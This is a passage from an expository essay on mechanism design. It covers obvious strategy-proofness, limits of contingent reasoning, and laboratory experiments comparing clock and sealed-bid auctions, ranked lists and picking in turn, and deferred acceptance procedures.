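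Practice in the easier version did not carry over either. When subjects switched to voting simultaneously after 90 rounds of voting second, the share who voted correctly fell by about 54 percentage points. They had evidently learned how to vote when they saw a split, but not why they should vote as if there were a split when they couldn't see the other votes.

A market experiment by Ngangoué and Weizsäcker, which Cohen and Li also discuss, gave a similar result. Subjects traded an asset after someone else's trade had moved its price, so the price contained information about what the other trader knew. Among subjects who had to place an order before they saw the price, 37% of the trades that could reveal whether they ignored this information were consistent with ignoring it, compared with 19% among subjects who saw the price first.

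Seeing the votes or the price leaves people with fewer cases to consider and removes their uncertainty about which case is the true one. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) set out to separate these two effects in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*. They found that uncertainty itself makes people worse at maximising their payoffs and accounts for a substantial part of the difficulty of contingent reasoning. They call the advantage lost under uncertainty the "Power of Certainty".

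Obvious dominance does not account for this effect, since it depends only on the range of outcomes and not on whether one of them is certain. Yet certainty may be part of what makes a clock auction easy, because a bidder always knows that she will get exactly zero if she quits.

### Confused about the game or about the opponents

In most models of limited reasoning before Li's, players understand the rules but misjudge each other. Level-k theory, for example, starts with level-0 players, who choose without thinking strategically. Level-1 players choose their best response to level 0, level-2 players choose theirs to level 1, and so on.

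In cursed equilibrium, which Eyster and Rabin proposed in 2005, players know how often the others take each action but neglect how those actions depend on what the others know. Cohen and Li illustrate this with a trade between two players that happens only if both accept. There are three equally likely states. If they trade, player 1 gains 3 in state 1, gains 1 in state 2 and loses 3 in state 3, while player 2 gets the opposite. Player 1 knows only whether the state is 3, and player 2 knows only whether it is 1.

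Player 1 accepts unless the state is 3. Suppose player 2 knows that the state is 2 or 3. If she thinks it through, she realises that player 1 will accept only in state 2, where she would lose 1, so she declines. If she is cursed, she believes that the two states are equally likely and that player 1 accepts half the time whatever the state. She sees a one-in-four chance of losing 1 and a one-in-four chance of gaining 3, which is worth 0.5 on average, so she accepts.

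Neither theory can explain why people overbid in a second-price auction. A dominant strategy is a best response to anything the others might do, so it is also a best response to any mistaken belief about them. Li points out that such theories therefore predict no mistakes in a strategy-proof mechanism, except by level-0 players, who do not respond to anything. The theories do allow overbidding when two bids are tied. If a bidder values the item at $10 and is certain that no rival will bid between $10 and $12, she may as well bid $12, but she has no reason to prefer it.

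Cursed equilibrium predicts mistakes in the 2014 voting experiment, which is consistent with Li's point. Voting blue is best there only because the computers' votes depend on the color of the ball in a particular way. A cursed voter ignores that dependence, so she sees no reason to vote blue when most of the balls are red. In a private-value auction, by contrast, bidding one's value is best whatever the rivals' bids depend on.

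Cohen and Li revised the theory because cursed players do not learn even from what they see. If player 1 openly accepts the trade before player 2 decides, player 2 should infer that the state is 2, but in ordinary cursed equilibrium she still accepts. In Cohen and Li's sequential version, a player draws correct conclusions from events she has observed but neglects the information in events she only imagines. Player 2 therefore declines after seeing player 1 accept, although she would have accepted if they had decided at the same time. Their version also accounts for the gap between 22% and 76% in the voting experiment.

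This brings the theory close to Li's account of why dynamic mechanisms help, but it does not make dominant strategies any harder to find. A player in Cohen and Li's model still chooses a best response to a conjecture about the other players and about chance. In a private-value auction, honest bidding is a best response to every such conjecture because it is best whatever the rivals bid. The revised theory can explain why people bid differently in clock and sealed-bid auctions when the item has a common value, since the price then carries information about the item's worth, but not why they do so when each bidder already knows her own value. Explaining that requires a theory in which participants misunderstand the game or cannot reason it through.

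### Comparing neighbouring strategies

Zhang gives the participant a different limitation. She can reason about only a few cases at a time, and she compares each strategy only with others close to it. In the auction with whole-dollar bids from $0 to $7, where a tie means no sale, a bidder with a value of $3.50 should bid $4. Suppose she considers bidding $7 and compares it with $6. The two bids give different results only when the highest rival bid is $6, in which case bidding $7 wins at a loss of $2.50. So she moves down to $6, and by the same reasoning to $5 and then $4. She stops at $4 because bidding $3 would only miss a chance to buy at $3. If she starts from $0, she moves up and also stops at $4.

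Zhang's general definition uses a neighbour relation, which specifies the strategies that a participant compares with each other. One strategy improves on another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. The participant keeps switching to a neighbour that improves on her current strategy until no neighbour does. A mechanism is local improvement solvable if, whatever her type, all the strategies at which she might stop give her the same payoff as each other in every case. Zhang proves that, in such a mechanism, the strategies at which she might stop are exactly her dominant strategies.

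Every mechanism that is solvable in this sense is therefore strategy-proof. The two conditions are equivalent if every strategy counts as a neighbour of every other. Solvability is harder to achieve when strategies have fewer neighbours, because a participant may stop at a strategy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Suppose three options in a row are worth 1, 0 and 2, and she compares only adjacent ones. If she starts at the option worth 1, she stays there because its only neighbour is worth 0.

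Zhang applies the same idea to ranked lists, where two lists are neighbours if they differ by swapping two adjacent entries. In serial dictatorship, top trading cycles and deferred acceptance, such a swap either changes nothing for the participant or gives her one of the two swapped items instead of the other. She can therefore start from any list and fix one misplaced pair at a time until she reaches her true ranking. Each swap must affect what she gets in some possible case, or she might stop too early.

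The argument is less convincing for deferred acceptance than for serial dictatorship. In serial dictatorship, a participant can see from the rules that a swap affects only the two items. In deferred acceptance, a swap changes which schools she applies to first, which can set off a chain of rejections among other students. All of this affects her only through the two swapped schools, but that follows from strategy-proofness, which is what she is trying to establish. Zhang recognises that participants need some way to learn this and suggests that a dynamic procedure could show them.

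The smallest change to a strategy in a game tree is a change to one action at one information set. Zhang uses such changes to define action dominance. It requires that, at every information set the recommended strategy reaches, the recommended action does at least as well as any other action when the behaviour of the other players, the outcome of chance and the participant's own actions at her other information sets are held fixed. This must be true for every way of fixing them. Action dominance and strong obvious dominance, which Pycia and Troyan proposed for participants who cannot plan their own later moves, bring the number of conditions to four.

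| How she compares cases | Her later moves follow the recommended plan | Her later moves could be anything |
|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | Dominance | Action dominance |
| Worst case against best case | Obvious dominance | Strong obvious dominance |

Strong obvious dominance implies both obvious dominance and action dominance, and each of these implies dominance. Neither obvious dominance nor action dominance implies the other, and a strategy can have both without being strongly obviously dominant.

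The two auctions show that neither condition implies the other. In a sealed-bid auction a bidder makes only one decision and has no later moves to consider, so honest bidding is action dominant simply because it is dominant. It is not obviously dominant, however. In a clock auction honest bidding is obviously dominant but not action dominant, because a bidder with a value of $10 who stays in at $6 and then fails to quit may win at $50, which is worse than quitting at $6.

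A simpler example has only one player. Going left leads to a choice between $10 and nothing, and going right leads to a choice between $5 and nothing. Going left and taking the $10 is obviously dominant because every other outcome is worse. Going left is not action dominant, because a player who would take nothing after going left but the $5 after going right does better by going right.

Zhang links the two parts of the theory with a theorem. Suppose a participant compares only strategies that differ in one action, and any two of her dominant strategies choose the same action at every information set both reach. The game is then local improvement solvable for her exactly when she has an action dominant strategy whose recommended action is strictly better than each alternative in at least one case, whatever her other moves.

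Zhang's main argument that obvious dominance misses something uses a game in which two players each pick a number. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 10, and each player receives her own number plus 20 times the other's. Each player should pick 10, since raising her number by one always raises her payoff by one. But picking 10 is not obviously dominant, because it could pay as little as 10, while picking 9 could pay as much as 209. Zhang proves that no strategy-proof game tree with these outcomes is OSP either. If each player instead received the sum of the two numbers, there would be an OSP version, in which the players take turns raising their numbers. The choice seems equally easy in both games, so it is odd that only one of them has an OSP version.

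Obvious dominance can also classify hard problems as easy, as it does with Li's mathematics quiz. If White can force a win from some chess position, a strategy that does so is obviously dominant, because its worst outcome is a win. Yet Li notes that real players often miss the winning line, even in positions where computers have found it. Filling in a Sudoku correctly is obviously dominant for the same reason as answering the quiz correctly. Zhang's condition, by contrast, classifies Sudoku as hard. If two cells are wrong, correcting one of them still leaves a wrong solution, so a solver who changes one cell at a time gets no sign of progress.

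People overbid in the sealed-bid auction even though it passes Zhang's test, which is a weakness of the theory. Zhang answers that comparing neighbours helps only people who think of doing it. A clock auction prompts the comparison because bidders must decide at each price whether to quit or stay one step longer. Some evidence supports this. When subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock play them out, their bidding improved about half as much as in a full clock auction, although they faced the same strategic decision as in a sealed-bid auction. But Zhang acknowledges that they may simply have learned from watching. The theory also has no formal account of what makes a comparison noticeable, and its results depend on which neighbours the analyst chooses. For example, Sudoku would pass the test if the analyst let a solver compare every completed grid with every other.

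### A real reasoner or an extreme case

Few people are as limited as the agent in Li's theorem. In Esponda and Vespa's auction, the computer had three possible bids, and about two-thirds of the subjects avoided overbidding even in the ordinary presentation. Some may have been lucky, but people can often handle three cases. Li's agent cannot compare strategies across even two cases, and the obviousness test does not take the number of cases into account.

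One reply is that an extreme agent is useful to a designer who does not know how her participants think. A person who understands more than Li's agent about how outcomes are related will confuse fewer games with the true one. A strategy that is dominant in every game Li's agent might have in mind is therefore also dominant in every game this person might have in mind. The designer can rely on obvious dominance without knowing who is confused about what. This is a good reason to value an OSP mechanism, but not a reason to think that people will do badly in a mechanism that is not OSP. The number-picking game is a clear case where they should do well.

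In other respects, Li's agent is more capable than real people. She knows every outcome that could follow each of her plans, however long the game, and she never departs from a plan once she has made it. In the 2014 experiment, about a quarter of the subjects failed to vote blue consistently even when they could see that the computers had split. The obviousness test therefore describes an agent with one extreme limitation and no others, and a designer might meet participants who are less capable than that.

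Li accepts that mechanisms can be difficult in several ways and that the right standard of simplicity depends on who is taking part. But he argues that economists need formal standards, even imperfect ones, because simplicity often conflicts with goals such as efficiency and revenue, and they cannot study the trade-off if only the other goals are formally defined. He also distrusts experts' intuitions about simplicity, since people who know game theory find it hard to imagine not knowing it.

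In a talk, Zhang and Levin suggest a way to model people who are neither fully rational nor as limited as Li's agent. A participant divides the possible states into groups and compares two options group by group. Within each group, she has to compare the worst outcome of one option with the best outcome of the other. If each state is its own group, this comparison is ordinary dominance, and if all states form a single group, it is obvious dominance.

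Suppose option U pays 20, 11, 5 and 8 in four states, while option D pays 25, 22, 10 and 20. D is not obviously better overall, since it might pay 10 and U might pay 20. But someone who separates the first two states from the last two can see that D is better. In the first group D pays at least 22 and U at most 20, and in the second D pays at least 10 and U at most 8. If U instead paid 21, 13, 11 and 16, and D paid 25, 15, 12 and 20, this grouping would not be enough. D would still be better in every state, but in the first group it might pay 15 while U might pay 21.

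The contingent presentation of Esponda and Vespa's vote in effect supplies such a grouping. If the ball is black, voting black earns $5 and voting white earns nothing. If the ball is white, both votes earn $5. Dividing the possibilities by color therefore makes voting black obviously dominant within each group. Grouping the cases this way for people reduced errors from 84.8% to 46%. A designer who knew how participants group cases on their own could use a weaker condition than obvious dominance and run more kinds of mechanism. Zhang and Levin left the question of where these groupings come from to future work.

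## Experiments with people

If people misreport because they cannot reason case by case, they should report truthfully more often under an OSP mechanism than under a non-OSP mechanism for the same rule. The 1987 auction experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin gave some support to this prediction, but it had only two groups of bidders in each format, and bids within a group were not independent because its members bid against each other repeatedly. Li ran a larger test at Ohio State University in August 2015, with 144 students in 36 groups of four.

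### Three pairs of mechanisms

Li compared three pairs of mechanisms. The two mechanisms in each pair produce the same outcome if everyone is honest, but only one of them is OSP.

The first pair was the second-price auction and the ascending clock auction, with a money prize. The computer set each bidder's value by adding an amount between $10 and $110, drawn once for the whole group, to an amount between $0 and $20, drawn separately for each bidder. Each bidder knew only her own total. This kept the four values within $20 of each other, so even a bidder with a low value had some chance of winning and a reason to bid carefully. Eighteen groups submitted sealed bids for ten rounds, and the other eighteen used a clock that showed how many bidders were still in. The instructions did not mention dominant strategies or recommend any way to play.

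Li measured errors by the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. In a standard auction, this gap is the difference between the closing price and the price under honest bidding.

| Auction | Rounds | Mean error, sealed bids | Mean error, clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| "+X" | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| "+X" | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

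With honest bidding, the winner would have expected a profit of about $4, and the early error under sealed bids was twice that. Sealed bidders improved with practice, but their errors in the last five rounds were still larger than those of clock bidders in the first five.

People might do well in a clock auction because most have seen something like one before. To address this objection, Li invented the "+X" auctions, a variant of each format that would be new to everyone. The computer drew an amount X between $0 and $3 and kept it secret until the end of the round. In the sealed version, the highest bidder won only if she beat the second-highest bid by more than X, and she paid the second-highest bid plus X. In the clock version, the price kept rising for another X dollars after only one bidder was left, and she won if she stayed in until it stopped. The screen did not show whether one or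 two bidders remained. Honest bidding is still dominant in both versions, and it is obviously dominant in the clock version.

The clock auction kept its advantage in the "+X" variant, which makes familiarity from outside the laboratory a less likely explanation. But every group played the "+X" auctions after ten rounds of the corresponding standard format, so clock bidders already had experience with clock auctions, and the results do not show how complete beginners would bid.

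### Lists and turns

The third pair was two versions of serial dictatorship, one with ranked lists and one with picks in turn. Four subjects divided four money prizes worth between $0 and $1.25, and everyone could see each prize's value. Each subject also learned her priority score, a random number from 1 to 10.

When subjects submitted ranked lists, 36% of games ended in a different outcome from the one honest play would have produced, compared with 7% when subjects picked in turn. With practice, this rate fell from 43% in the first five rounds to 29% in the last five for lists, while it stayed between 6% and 8% for turns.

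These rates are per game and understate how often individuals erred. Subjects made a mistake in 29% of the lists. If those mistakes had been independent, about three-quarters of games would have contained at least one, so many mistakes evidently did not affect the outcome. The most common mistake was to rank the second-best prize first and the best prize second.

In February 2017, Li repeated this comparison with 404 new subjects who played only once, for prizes of up to $15. The failure rates were 40% with lists and 8% with turns. Subjects who submitted a wrong list lost $2.30 on average. The prizes were twelve times as large as before, yet the failure rate with lists was close to the 44% in the first round of the original experiment, so small stakes are not a good explanation for the errors.

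The serial dictatorship results also count against explanations based on generosity or spite. Subjects divided a fixed total, so one person's gain was always someone else's loss, whereas bids in an auction can change the bidders' combined earnings. Theories of generosity or spite usually predict different behavior in these two situations, but the OSP version did better in both.

Another candidate is quantal response equilibrium, a standard model in which people make mistakes at random, but less often when a mistake would lose them more. In a clock auction, a bidder decides at every price whether to stay, so she has many chances to quit too early by accident. Li's simulations of the model produced larger errors with the clock than with sealed bids, whereas the people in the experiment made smaller errors with the clock.

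### Taking the clock apart

A clock auction differs from a sealed-bid auction in several ways, and only one of them makes it OSP. Bidders watch a price rise, decide live whether to stay, and usually see when others quit. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these features in *Obviousness around the Clock*. Their experiment ran in Berlin in late 2017, using Li's interface, translated instructions and random draws, with 64 to 72 people in each of five formats.

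| Format | How subjects bid | What they saw during the auction | OSP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | In advance | Nothing | No |
| Blind replay | In advance | A clock playing out the bids | No |
| Full replay | In advance | The clock and the number of bidders left | No |
| Blind clock | Live | The clock | Yes |
| Full clock | Live | The clock and the number of bidders left | Yes |

In the two replay formats, subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock auction in which the computer made each subject quit at the price she had bid. Subjects could not act during the clock auction, so both formats were still second-price auctions.

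The cleanest test of obviousness compares the blind replay with the blind clock. A bidder has the same strategies in both formats, with the same consequences. The only difference is that she bids live in the blind clock, which makes honest bidding obviously dominant there.

Results for plain sealed bids and the full clock matched Li's almost exactly. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch then measured how much each step between these two formats contributed to the improvement, excluding the first three rounds. Moving from sealed bids to the blind replay accounted for about 50% of it. Live bidding added 12%, which was not statistically significant. Showing live bidders how many others were left accounted for nearly 40%, although this information is useless to a bidder who knows her own value.

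The replay also changed the kind of mistake people made. In the first round, subjects in every format bid too low. With plain sealed bids, they then began to bid above their values, and eventually about 40% of bids were more than €1 too high. In the other four formats, this share stayed below 20%.

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch attribute the difference to how bidders think about their choice. With plain sealed bids, subjects behaved as if they were choosing from all possible bids at once. When the auction included a clock, even one that ran only after they had bid, they behaved as if they started low and kept asking whether to go one step higher. A bidder who thinks this way may stop too soon but is less likely to bid too high. This explanation rests on a statistical model fitted to the bids, so the evidence for it is less direct than the comparison of formats.

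The small contribution of live bidding depends on the order of the steps in the analysis and on leaving out the early rounds. If subjects first see the number of bidders left in a replay and only then bid live, the first change accounts for 25% of the improvement, which leaves about 25% for live bidding. In round 1, bids were off by about €12 to €15 in the three sealed formats and €6 to €10 in the two live ones. Over all ten standard rounds, subjects in the blind clock bid closer to their values than subjects in the blind replay by an average of €2.81, a statistically significant difference.

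Part of this early lead arises because subjects in the replay see their first clock only after making their first bid. When Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch matched each replay round with the previous round of the live auction, the difference fell to €0.71 and was no longer significant, so live bidding seems to save people about one round of learning. They also suggest that the early lead may come from familiarity with live auctions, since the OSP formats had no early lead in the "+X" auctions. But those subjects had already played ten rounds, so this is a weak test of how beginners behave.

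Obviousness therefore does not explain well why experienced bidders do better in some formats than in others. It does not explain the largest improvement, which was between two formats that both fail the test, or the next largest, which was between two that both pass it. It was better at predicting how people bid the first time. First bids may matter more to a designer because, as Li points out, people take part in school choice and some high-stakes auctions only once. The one-shot serial dictatorship is better evidence that the theory applies to first-time play, because subjects had no earlier rounds to learn from and the OSP version still did far better.

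### Making the list easier

Serial dictatorship with turns has an advantage unrelated to incentives, since picking one item is less work than ranking all of them. Hakimov and Khanna (2026), in *Complexity Beyond Incentives*, measured the size of this advantage. The 810 student subjects took part in a simulated college admission with 27 applicants and 27 places. Each place combined one of three universities, one of three fields and one of three tuition levels. Subjects received a formula for scoring these features and had to work out which places were best, so they could not report their preferences honestly just by copying a list from the screen.

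Some subjects ranked all 27 places for a serial dictatorship, and others picked in turn. A third group also ranked all 27, but no places were at stake and the experimenters paid them for accuracy. Hakimov and Khanna calculated how often subjects chose, or ranked highest, the best place still available at their turn. For the third group, they simulated the turns.

Subjects who picked in turn got this right 84% of the time, compared with 56% for those who submitted lists for the serial dictatorship and 77% for those who were paid to submit accurate lists. Ranking 27 places is evidently hard even when nobody has a reason to strategise. But both groups that submitted lists had the same ranking to do, so the 21-point difference between them must have something to do with incentives. Picking in turn added another 7 or 8 points, which Hakimov and Khanna attribute to the simpler task.

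Confusion about strategy may not account for all 21 points. People paid for accuracy had a reason to get the whole list right, but in the serial dictatorship a subject's payoff depended on just one of her 27 places, so she may have taken less care. Subjects with exam marks between 31 and 70 out of 100 were right about 44% to 50% of the time, compared with about 77% for those with the highest marks and about 70% for those with the lowest. This pattern fits confusion about strategy, because applicants in the middle have the most room for second-guessing, but it also fits carelessness, because their lists have to be accurate over the widest range.

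A shorter form did not help. In most Chinese provinces, applicants rank universities first and then the majors within each university. Hakimov and Khanna tested a similar shortcut in which subjects ranked universities, fields and tuition levels separately and the computer built the full list. Accuracy fell to 48% overall, partly because subjects cannot express every preference on such a form. But even when university mattered most in a subject's formula, so that she could express her preferences exactly, the form had no significant advantage over the full list.

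Because of these mistakes, subjects who submitted full lists earned 8.8% less in total than they would have under honest play, while those who picked in turn earned 1.9% less. Among those who submitted lists, 44% preferred a place that had gone to someone with lower priority to their own, compared with 16% of those who picked in turn.

### Deferred acceptance in steps

Deferred acceptance can be used to test the theory against the idea that "dynamic is easier", because the two make opposite predictions. In the dynamic version, students apply to one school at a time and choose again after each rejection, instead of submitting a list. Honesty is then no longer dominant, let alone obviously dominant, even though the format looks simpler. Suppose a rival plans to try school A next if she is rejected early and school B if she is rejected late. Another student's first application may affect when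 the rival is rejected, and therefore whether the two compete for A. This cannot happen with lists, because the rival has fixed the order of her applications in advance.

*Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance* (Bó and Hakimov, 2020) compared submitting a ranked list with applying step by step, in markets with eight students and eight universities. Each subject played 20 rounds, with new preferences and grades each time. With lists, 48% of submissions were fully honest. When subjects applied step by step, 64% behaved honestly, meaning they always applied to the best university that had not yet rejected them. In a third version, subjects also saw the lowest grade each university was currently holding, and 70% applied to the best university still open to them.

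It is easier to count as honest in the step-by-step versions, because a subject who gets her first choice never reveals how she would have ordered the rest. To account for this, Bó and Hakimov counted a list as honest if it was correct down to the university the subject ended up with. Subjects were still honest more often in the step-by-step versions.

In all three versions, most mistakes were what Bó and Hakimov call skipping. A subject avoided a university because it was popular or her grade there was low, and aimed for one that seemed safer. With lists, misreporting cost subjects an average of €2.37 out of a possible €22.

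Bó and Hakimov think the step-by-step version helps because people quickly learn that skipping does not work. A subject who skips her favourite for a "safe" university and is then rejected there learns at once that her plan failed. With a list, she sees only the final result. They applied the same idea to auctions, where it implies that bidders should do worse with a clock that hides when others quit. Obvious strategy-proofness gives no reason to expect a difference. In Berlin, bidders' errors were on average €1.80 larger with the blind clock than with the full clock.

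Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz (2019), in *Static versus dynamic deferred acceptance in school choice*, found a much weaker effect. Their 192 students in Valencia played in markets with only four students and four schools, where everyone knew everyone's preferences and priorities. Honest play rose from 47% with lists to 55% in steps. But counting only the part of the list down to the best school a student could get in any stable matching, the average for lists is about 58%, and the advantage of steps disappears. (A matching is stable if no student prefers a school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority.) Stable matchings were more common in steps, at 77% against 64%, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four markets.

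Bó and Hakimov suggest that their own markets left more room for improvement because they were larger, so lists were longer and subjects received more feedback within a round. Their subjects were also uncertain about priorities.

Subjects in Valencia also used the reverse procedure, in which schools make offers and students accept or reject them. Honesty is not always best here. A student may gain by turning down a poor school, because that school then makes an offer to someone else, which can set off a chain that ends with a better offer for her. In theory, she should keep her true order but cut off the bottom of her list. When subjects submitted lists, only 51% did something of this kind. When they responded to real offers one at a time, 97% behaved consistently with this strategy. They almost never gave up a better school for a worse one, and they turned down their worst school far more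 often. Their average payoff was the highest of the four procedures, and 90% of the matchings were stable.

Deciding in steps therefore seems to help people pursue their interests, so a designer who wants honest reports gains from it only if honesty is people's best choice under the rule. The Valencia result also fits the evidence on contingent reasoning, since students with two offers in hand can compare them directly instead of imagining which offers might come, as they must when writing a list.

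### Disappointment and distrust

Some people may misreport on purpose. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin proposed that expectations-based loss aversion could explain choices that look like mistakes. According to this theory, people compare what they get with what they expected, and they feel a disappointment more strongly than a pleasant surprise of the same size. A person may therefore avoid ranking a long shot first, because doing so raises hopes that will probably be disappointed.

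Suppose school A is worth 10 to a student and school B is worth 8. If she ranks A first, she gets it with probability p and otherwise gets B. If she ranks B first, she gets B for certain. Ranking A first raises her average outcome by 2p. In a common version of the theory, it also costs her 2kp(1 − p) in expected disappointment, where k measures how much more losses weigh than gains. She is better off ranking B first whenever

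k(1 − p) > 1.

If k is 2, she puts B first unless her chance of getting A is at least one half. If k is 0, as in the standard theory, she always puts A first.

Loss aversion fits the habit of skipping popular schools, and it also fits the results of Li's serial dictatorships. A subject with low priority who swaps the top two prizes on her list avoids hoping for the best one. When she picks in turn, she already knows what is available, so she has no such hope to avoid. Loss aversion and trouble with contingent reasoning therefore both predict that people will do better when they pick in turn than when they submit lists. Neither this comparison nor the 21-point difference that Hakimov and Khanna found between their two groups with lists can separate the two explanations.

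Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues, in *Deferred Acceptance with News Utility*, tested loss aversion more directly in two experiments with 500 participants in total. Participants faced ten simulated school-assignment problems in one of four versions of deferred acceptance. The versions differed in whether students or schools made the proposals and whether students submitted lists or decided in steps. By design, a person without loss aversion would behave in the same straightforward way in every problem. The theory of loss aversion predicts large differences between versions and between problems, and the results matched. This is good evidence that some misreporting reflects what people want rather than a mistake, in which case explaining the incentives better would not remove it.

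Loss aversion is unlikely to be the full explanation. Bó and Hakimov found that skipping became less common in all three versions from the first ten rounds to the last ten. Learning easily explains this decline, but a stable dislike of disappointment would not obviously fade so fast. Feelings about the final result also don't easily explain the replay auctions in Berlin. Playing out sealed bids on a clock afterwards halved the rate of overbidding, even though a given bid led to the same result with or without the clock.

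Distrust is harder to assess. A person who submits a list has to trust the software to use it as described, while a person who picks a prize from those in front of her can see that she gets it. Distrust would therefore also make people do better when they take turns picking. The false assurances from the residency match and Google show that participants can have good reason to doubt a designer, but not how often such doubts cause misreporting. Subjects in Li's experiment received no such assurance, so disbelief in it cannot explain their errors. They might still have doubted that the computer followed the rules, which the experiment did not measure.

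## Stricter and looser standards of simplicity

In Li's experiment, a subject who picked a prize in turn made only one choice, while a bidder in the clock auction had to choose again at every price. The obviousness test does not reflect this difference because it assumes that a participant will carry out the rest of her plan correctly, however long it is. Some economists have proposed stricter standards for people who cannot plan far ahead, and others looser ones for people who can work out more than Li's agent can, or who lie only when the gain is easy to see.

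### Planning one's own moves

Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, describe an OSP game that few people would call simple. Two players take turns, and each receives one of 100 numbered objects. At each move, a player can either take an object on offer and leave, or pass. The first player likes object 100 best and object 1 second best. At her first move she can take object 1. Object 100 is not yet on offer, but she might still get it later.

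Passing is obviously dominant for her. If the other player takes an object within his first 50 moves, she may then choose anything she could have taken before, including object 1. If he takes one later, she may choose anything that is left, which includes object 1 or object 100 because he cannot have taken both. But she may have to pass dozens of times before she can have either. If she loses patience and takes anything else, she ends up with something worse than the object she turned down at the start. Pycia and Troyan note that shortening the game substantially would change which objects the players can get.

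They therefore limit how far ahead a participant can plan. At each decision she has a planning horizon, which consists of those of her own decisions, present and future, that she can plan now. Her planned action passes the test if

worst outcome of the planned action ≥ best outcome of any other action.

The worst outcome on the left is the worst that can happen if she keeps to her plan within the horizon, whatever she, the other players and chance do beyond it. A mechanism is strongly obviously strategy-proof if honest play passes the test when the horizon contains only her present decision. It is one-step simple if honest play passes when the horizon also contains her next decision. If the horizon contains all her later decisions, the test is the same as Li's. A shorter horizon makes the test harder to pass, because more of her own possible mistakes count against the planned action.

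Suppose a bidder values the item at $10 and the clock has reached $6. With one step of foresight, she can plan to stay now and quit at $7. She will then either win at $6 and gain $4 or leave with nothing, so staying is at least as good as quitting now. At $7 she replaces this plan with a new one, to stay and quit at $8. She continues in this way until the price passes $10, when staying can no longer gain her anything. She therefore bids honestly, even though she repeatedly abandons her plan to quit at the next price.

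A bidder who keeps revising her plans need not be irrational. Pycia and Troyan suggest that she can treat each plan as an argument for her present action, knowing that she may think again later. They connect this to Savage's contrast between "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it".

If the same bidder has no foresight at all, neither staying nor quitting at $6 meets the standard. She might fail to quit later and win at $50 if she stays, and she gives up a possible gain of $4 if she quits. A posted price avoids this problem. If a seller offers her the item for $7, she gains $3 by accepting and nothing by refusing, and she has no further decision to make.

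| Standard | Own moves she can plan | Ascending clock | Posted price | 100-object game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong obvious strategy-proofness | The present one | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| One-step simplicity | The present one and the next | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Obvious strategy-proofness | All of them | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Strong obvious strategy-proofness essentially permits only mechanisms in which each participant chooses once from a menu, as with posted prices or picking in turn. Such mechanisms suit even people who do not trust themselves to stick to a plan, but they can be inefficient. A seller who offers an item at $7 to one buyer after another may sell it to someone who values it at $8 before reaching someone who values it at $10. One-step simplicity allows mechanisms that avoid this loss. Pycia and Troyan prove that, in single-item auctions and similar problems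 with payments, any rule with an OSP form also has a one-step simple form. In other settings, each extra step of foresight can make new rules possible.

Pycia and Troyan also suggest that strong obvious strategy-proofness explains why posted prices are popular. They point to eBay, which began as an auction site and shifted mainly to posted prices in the 2000s. Simplicity may have contributed to the shift, but posted prices also let buyers purchase without waiting for an auction to end.

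### Beliefs about beliefs

Some mechanisms require participants to guess what others are thinking. Suppose a seller and a buyer write down offers at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. The seller wants to ask for as much as the buyer will pay, so she has to guess his offer. His offer depends on what he expects her to ask, and therefore on his beliefs about her costs and about her beliefs about him, and this reasoning can continue indefinitely.

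Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, look for mechanisms in which participants can choose a strategy based on their beliefs about other people's preferences (first-order beliefs), without forming beliefs about other people's beliefs (higher-order beliefs). This is Jiangtao Li, not Shengwu Li, who defined obvious strategy-proofness. They assume that each participant is certain the others will avoid dominated strategies, meaning strategies for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. A mechanism is strategically simple if, for any preferences and any first-order belief a participant may have, one strategy gives her the highest average payoff whichever undominated strategies the others use.

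Every strategy-proof mechanism qualifies, because a dominant strategy is best whatever the other agents do. A price-cap mechanism also qualifies, though it is not strategy-proof. The designer sets a maximum price, the seller names any price up to it or refuses to trade, and the buyer accepts or declines. The buyer should accept if the item is worth at least the price to him. The seller can rely on this, so she only has to consider how much he is likely to value the item.

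Suppose the cap is $8, the item costs the seller $3, and she thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 10. Her best price is $7, which gives her a 0.4 chance of making $4, or $1.60 on average. If she thought his value was between $1 and $6, her best price would be $5. Her best price depends on her belief about his value, so she has no dominant strategy, but she does not need to know what he believes about her.

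The price cap also allows more trade than a posted price. A posted price of $8 rules out a sale to a buyer who values the item at $7, whereas under a cap of $8 the seller can lower her price. Börgers and Li cite Hagerty and Rogerson's result that posted prices are the only strategy-proof mechanisms for this problem if trade is voluntary and the buyer's payment goes entirely to the seller.

The gain is larger in voting, where the only strategy-proof rules for three or more outcomes are dictatorships. A strategically simple rule can let a chairperson pick two options and the rest of the committee choose between them by majority vote. The members should vote honestly, and the chairperson needs only a belief about their preferences.

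Strategic simplicity still allows mechanisms that require contingent reasoning. For example, a seller might choose the minimum price for a second-price auction, expecting everyone to bid their true value. People often bid too high in these auctions, so her calculation could be badly wrong. The price cap is safer because the buyer only has to accept or reject an offer.

### Lies that are hard to see

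Troyan and Morrill (2020), in *Obvious manipulations*, accept mechanisms in which lying sometimes pays, as long as the profitable lies are hard to see. Their standard requires two comparisons between honesty and each possible lie:

best outcome of honesty ≥ best outcome of the lie,

worst outcome of honesty ≥ worst outcome of the lie.

The best and worst outcomes are those possible across all the reports the others might make. A lie that violates either condition is an obvious manipulation, and a mechanism with no such lies is called not obviously manipulable (NOM). Troyan and Morrill prove that a profitable lie is obvious in this sense exactly when Li's agent could recognise it as profitable.

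An auction in which the winner pays her own bid fails the best-case test. A bidder who values the item at $10 gains nothing by bidding $10, whether she wins or loses, but she may gain $4 by bidding $6.

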